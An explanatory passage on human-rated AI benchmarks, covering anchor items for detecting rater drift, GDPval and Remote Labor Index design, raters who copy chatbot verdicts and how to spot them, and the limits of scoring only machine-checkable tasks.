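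Researchers can detect changes in raters between rounds by mixing some old outputs (anchors) into each new round without telling the raters which they are. The anchors stay the same, so if their average score falls, the raters have changed. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 anchors rated once in each round, the estimated change has a standard error of √(2 ÷ 100), or 0.14 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of about 0.3. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about 800 anchors, which may be more than the number of new outputs in the round.

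Subtracting the shift in the anchors' scores from the new scores corrects for a general change in strictness, but not for a change in taste. If raters have grown tired of bulleted lists, they will lower their scores most for systems that use many lists. The anchors should therefore come from several systems with different styles, so that researchers can see whether all the anchors' scores shifted by a similar amount.

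GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI work with the same human professional's work each time. This partly anchors their scores, because a stricter evaluator will probably be stricter with both. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with stronger models' output as AI improves, so that the benchmark can still measure further progress. The new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones unless graders judged some work against both the old and the new standard.

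#### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater paid per item can save time by pasting both letters into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The benchmark then measures the chatbot's preferences, but the results are labelled as human judgement. Ordinary quality checks may miss this, because the chatbot's answers show attention to the task, follow the instructions and include a plausible justification.

Raters who copy a chatbot also undo much of the benefit of a large panel. If 10 out of 30 raters copy the same chatbot, they count as one rater with a third of the votes. The panel is then only as good as 7.5 independent raters, and the rater part of the standard error in the earlier example rises from 0.05 to 0.11. Measured agreement is likely to go up, however, so the panel will look more reliable than before.

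Researchers can record whether raters paste text and how long they work, and question a verdict that arrives in three minutes when the task usually takes an hour. They can also run the items through popular chatbots and look for raters who match one of them much more closely than they match other people. None of this proves cheating, since an honest rater may agree with a chatbot. Supervised sessions are more secure but cost more and exclude people who can't attend. Paying by the hour removes some of the reason to cheat.

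### Keeping only checkable tasks

A developer who finds these designs too expensive could keep only tasks that a program can mark. This removes the variation that raters introduce, and the test costs little to run and can be repeated by anyone. There is little reason to use human raters to test arithmetic, working code or factual recall.

GDPval's experts judged professional work on structure, style, appearance and relevance as well as correctness. They preferred Claude Opus 4.1 overall, largely for its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Scoring only instruction-following and calculations might well have put GPT-5 first.

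Even benchmarks with human graders leave out some difficult work. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects that require talking to a client, and work such as search engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, and when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI can do whole jobs. Restricting a benchmark further, to tasks a program can mark, would widen the gap between what it tests and what those jobs involve.

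Many tasks have a part that a program can check, so a benchmark can combine automated checks with human ratings. In the bathroom project, a program could compare the measurements with the client's plan and test whether the picture came from the 3D file. People would still have to judge whether the room looks good. Publishing the two scores separately would show readers which one depends on human raters.
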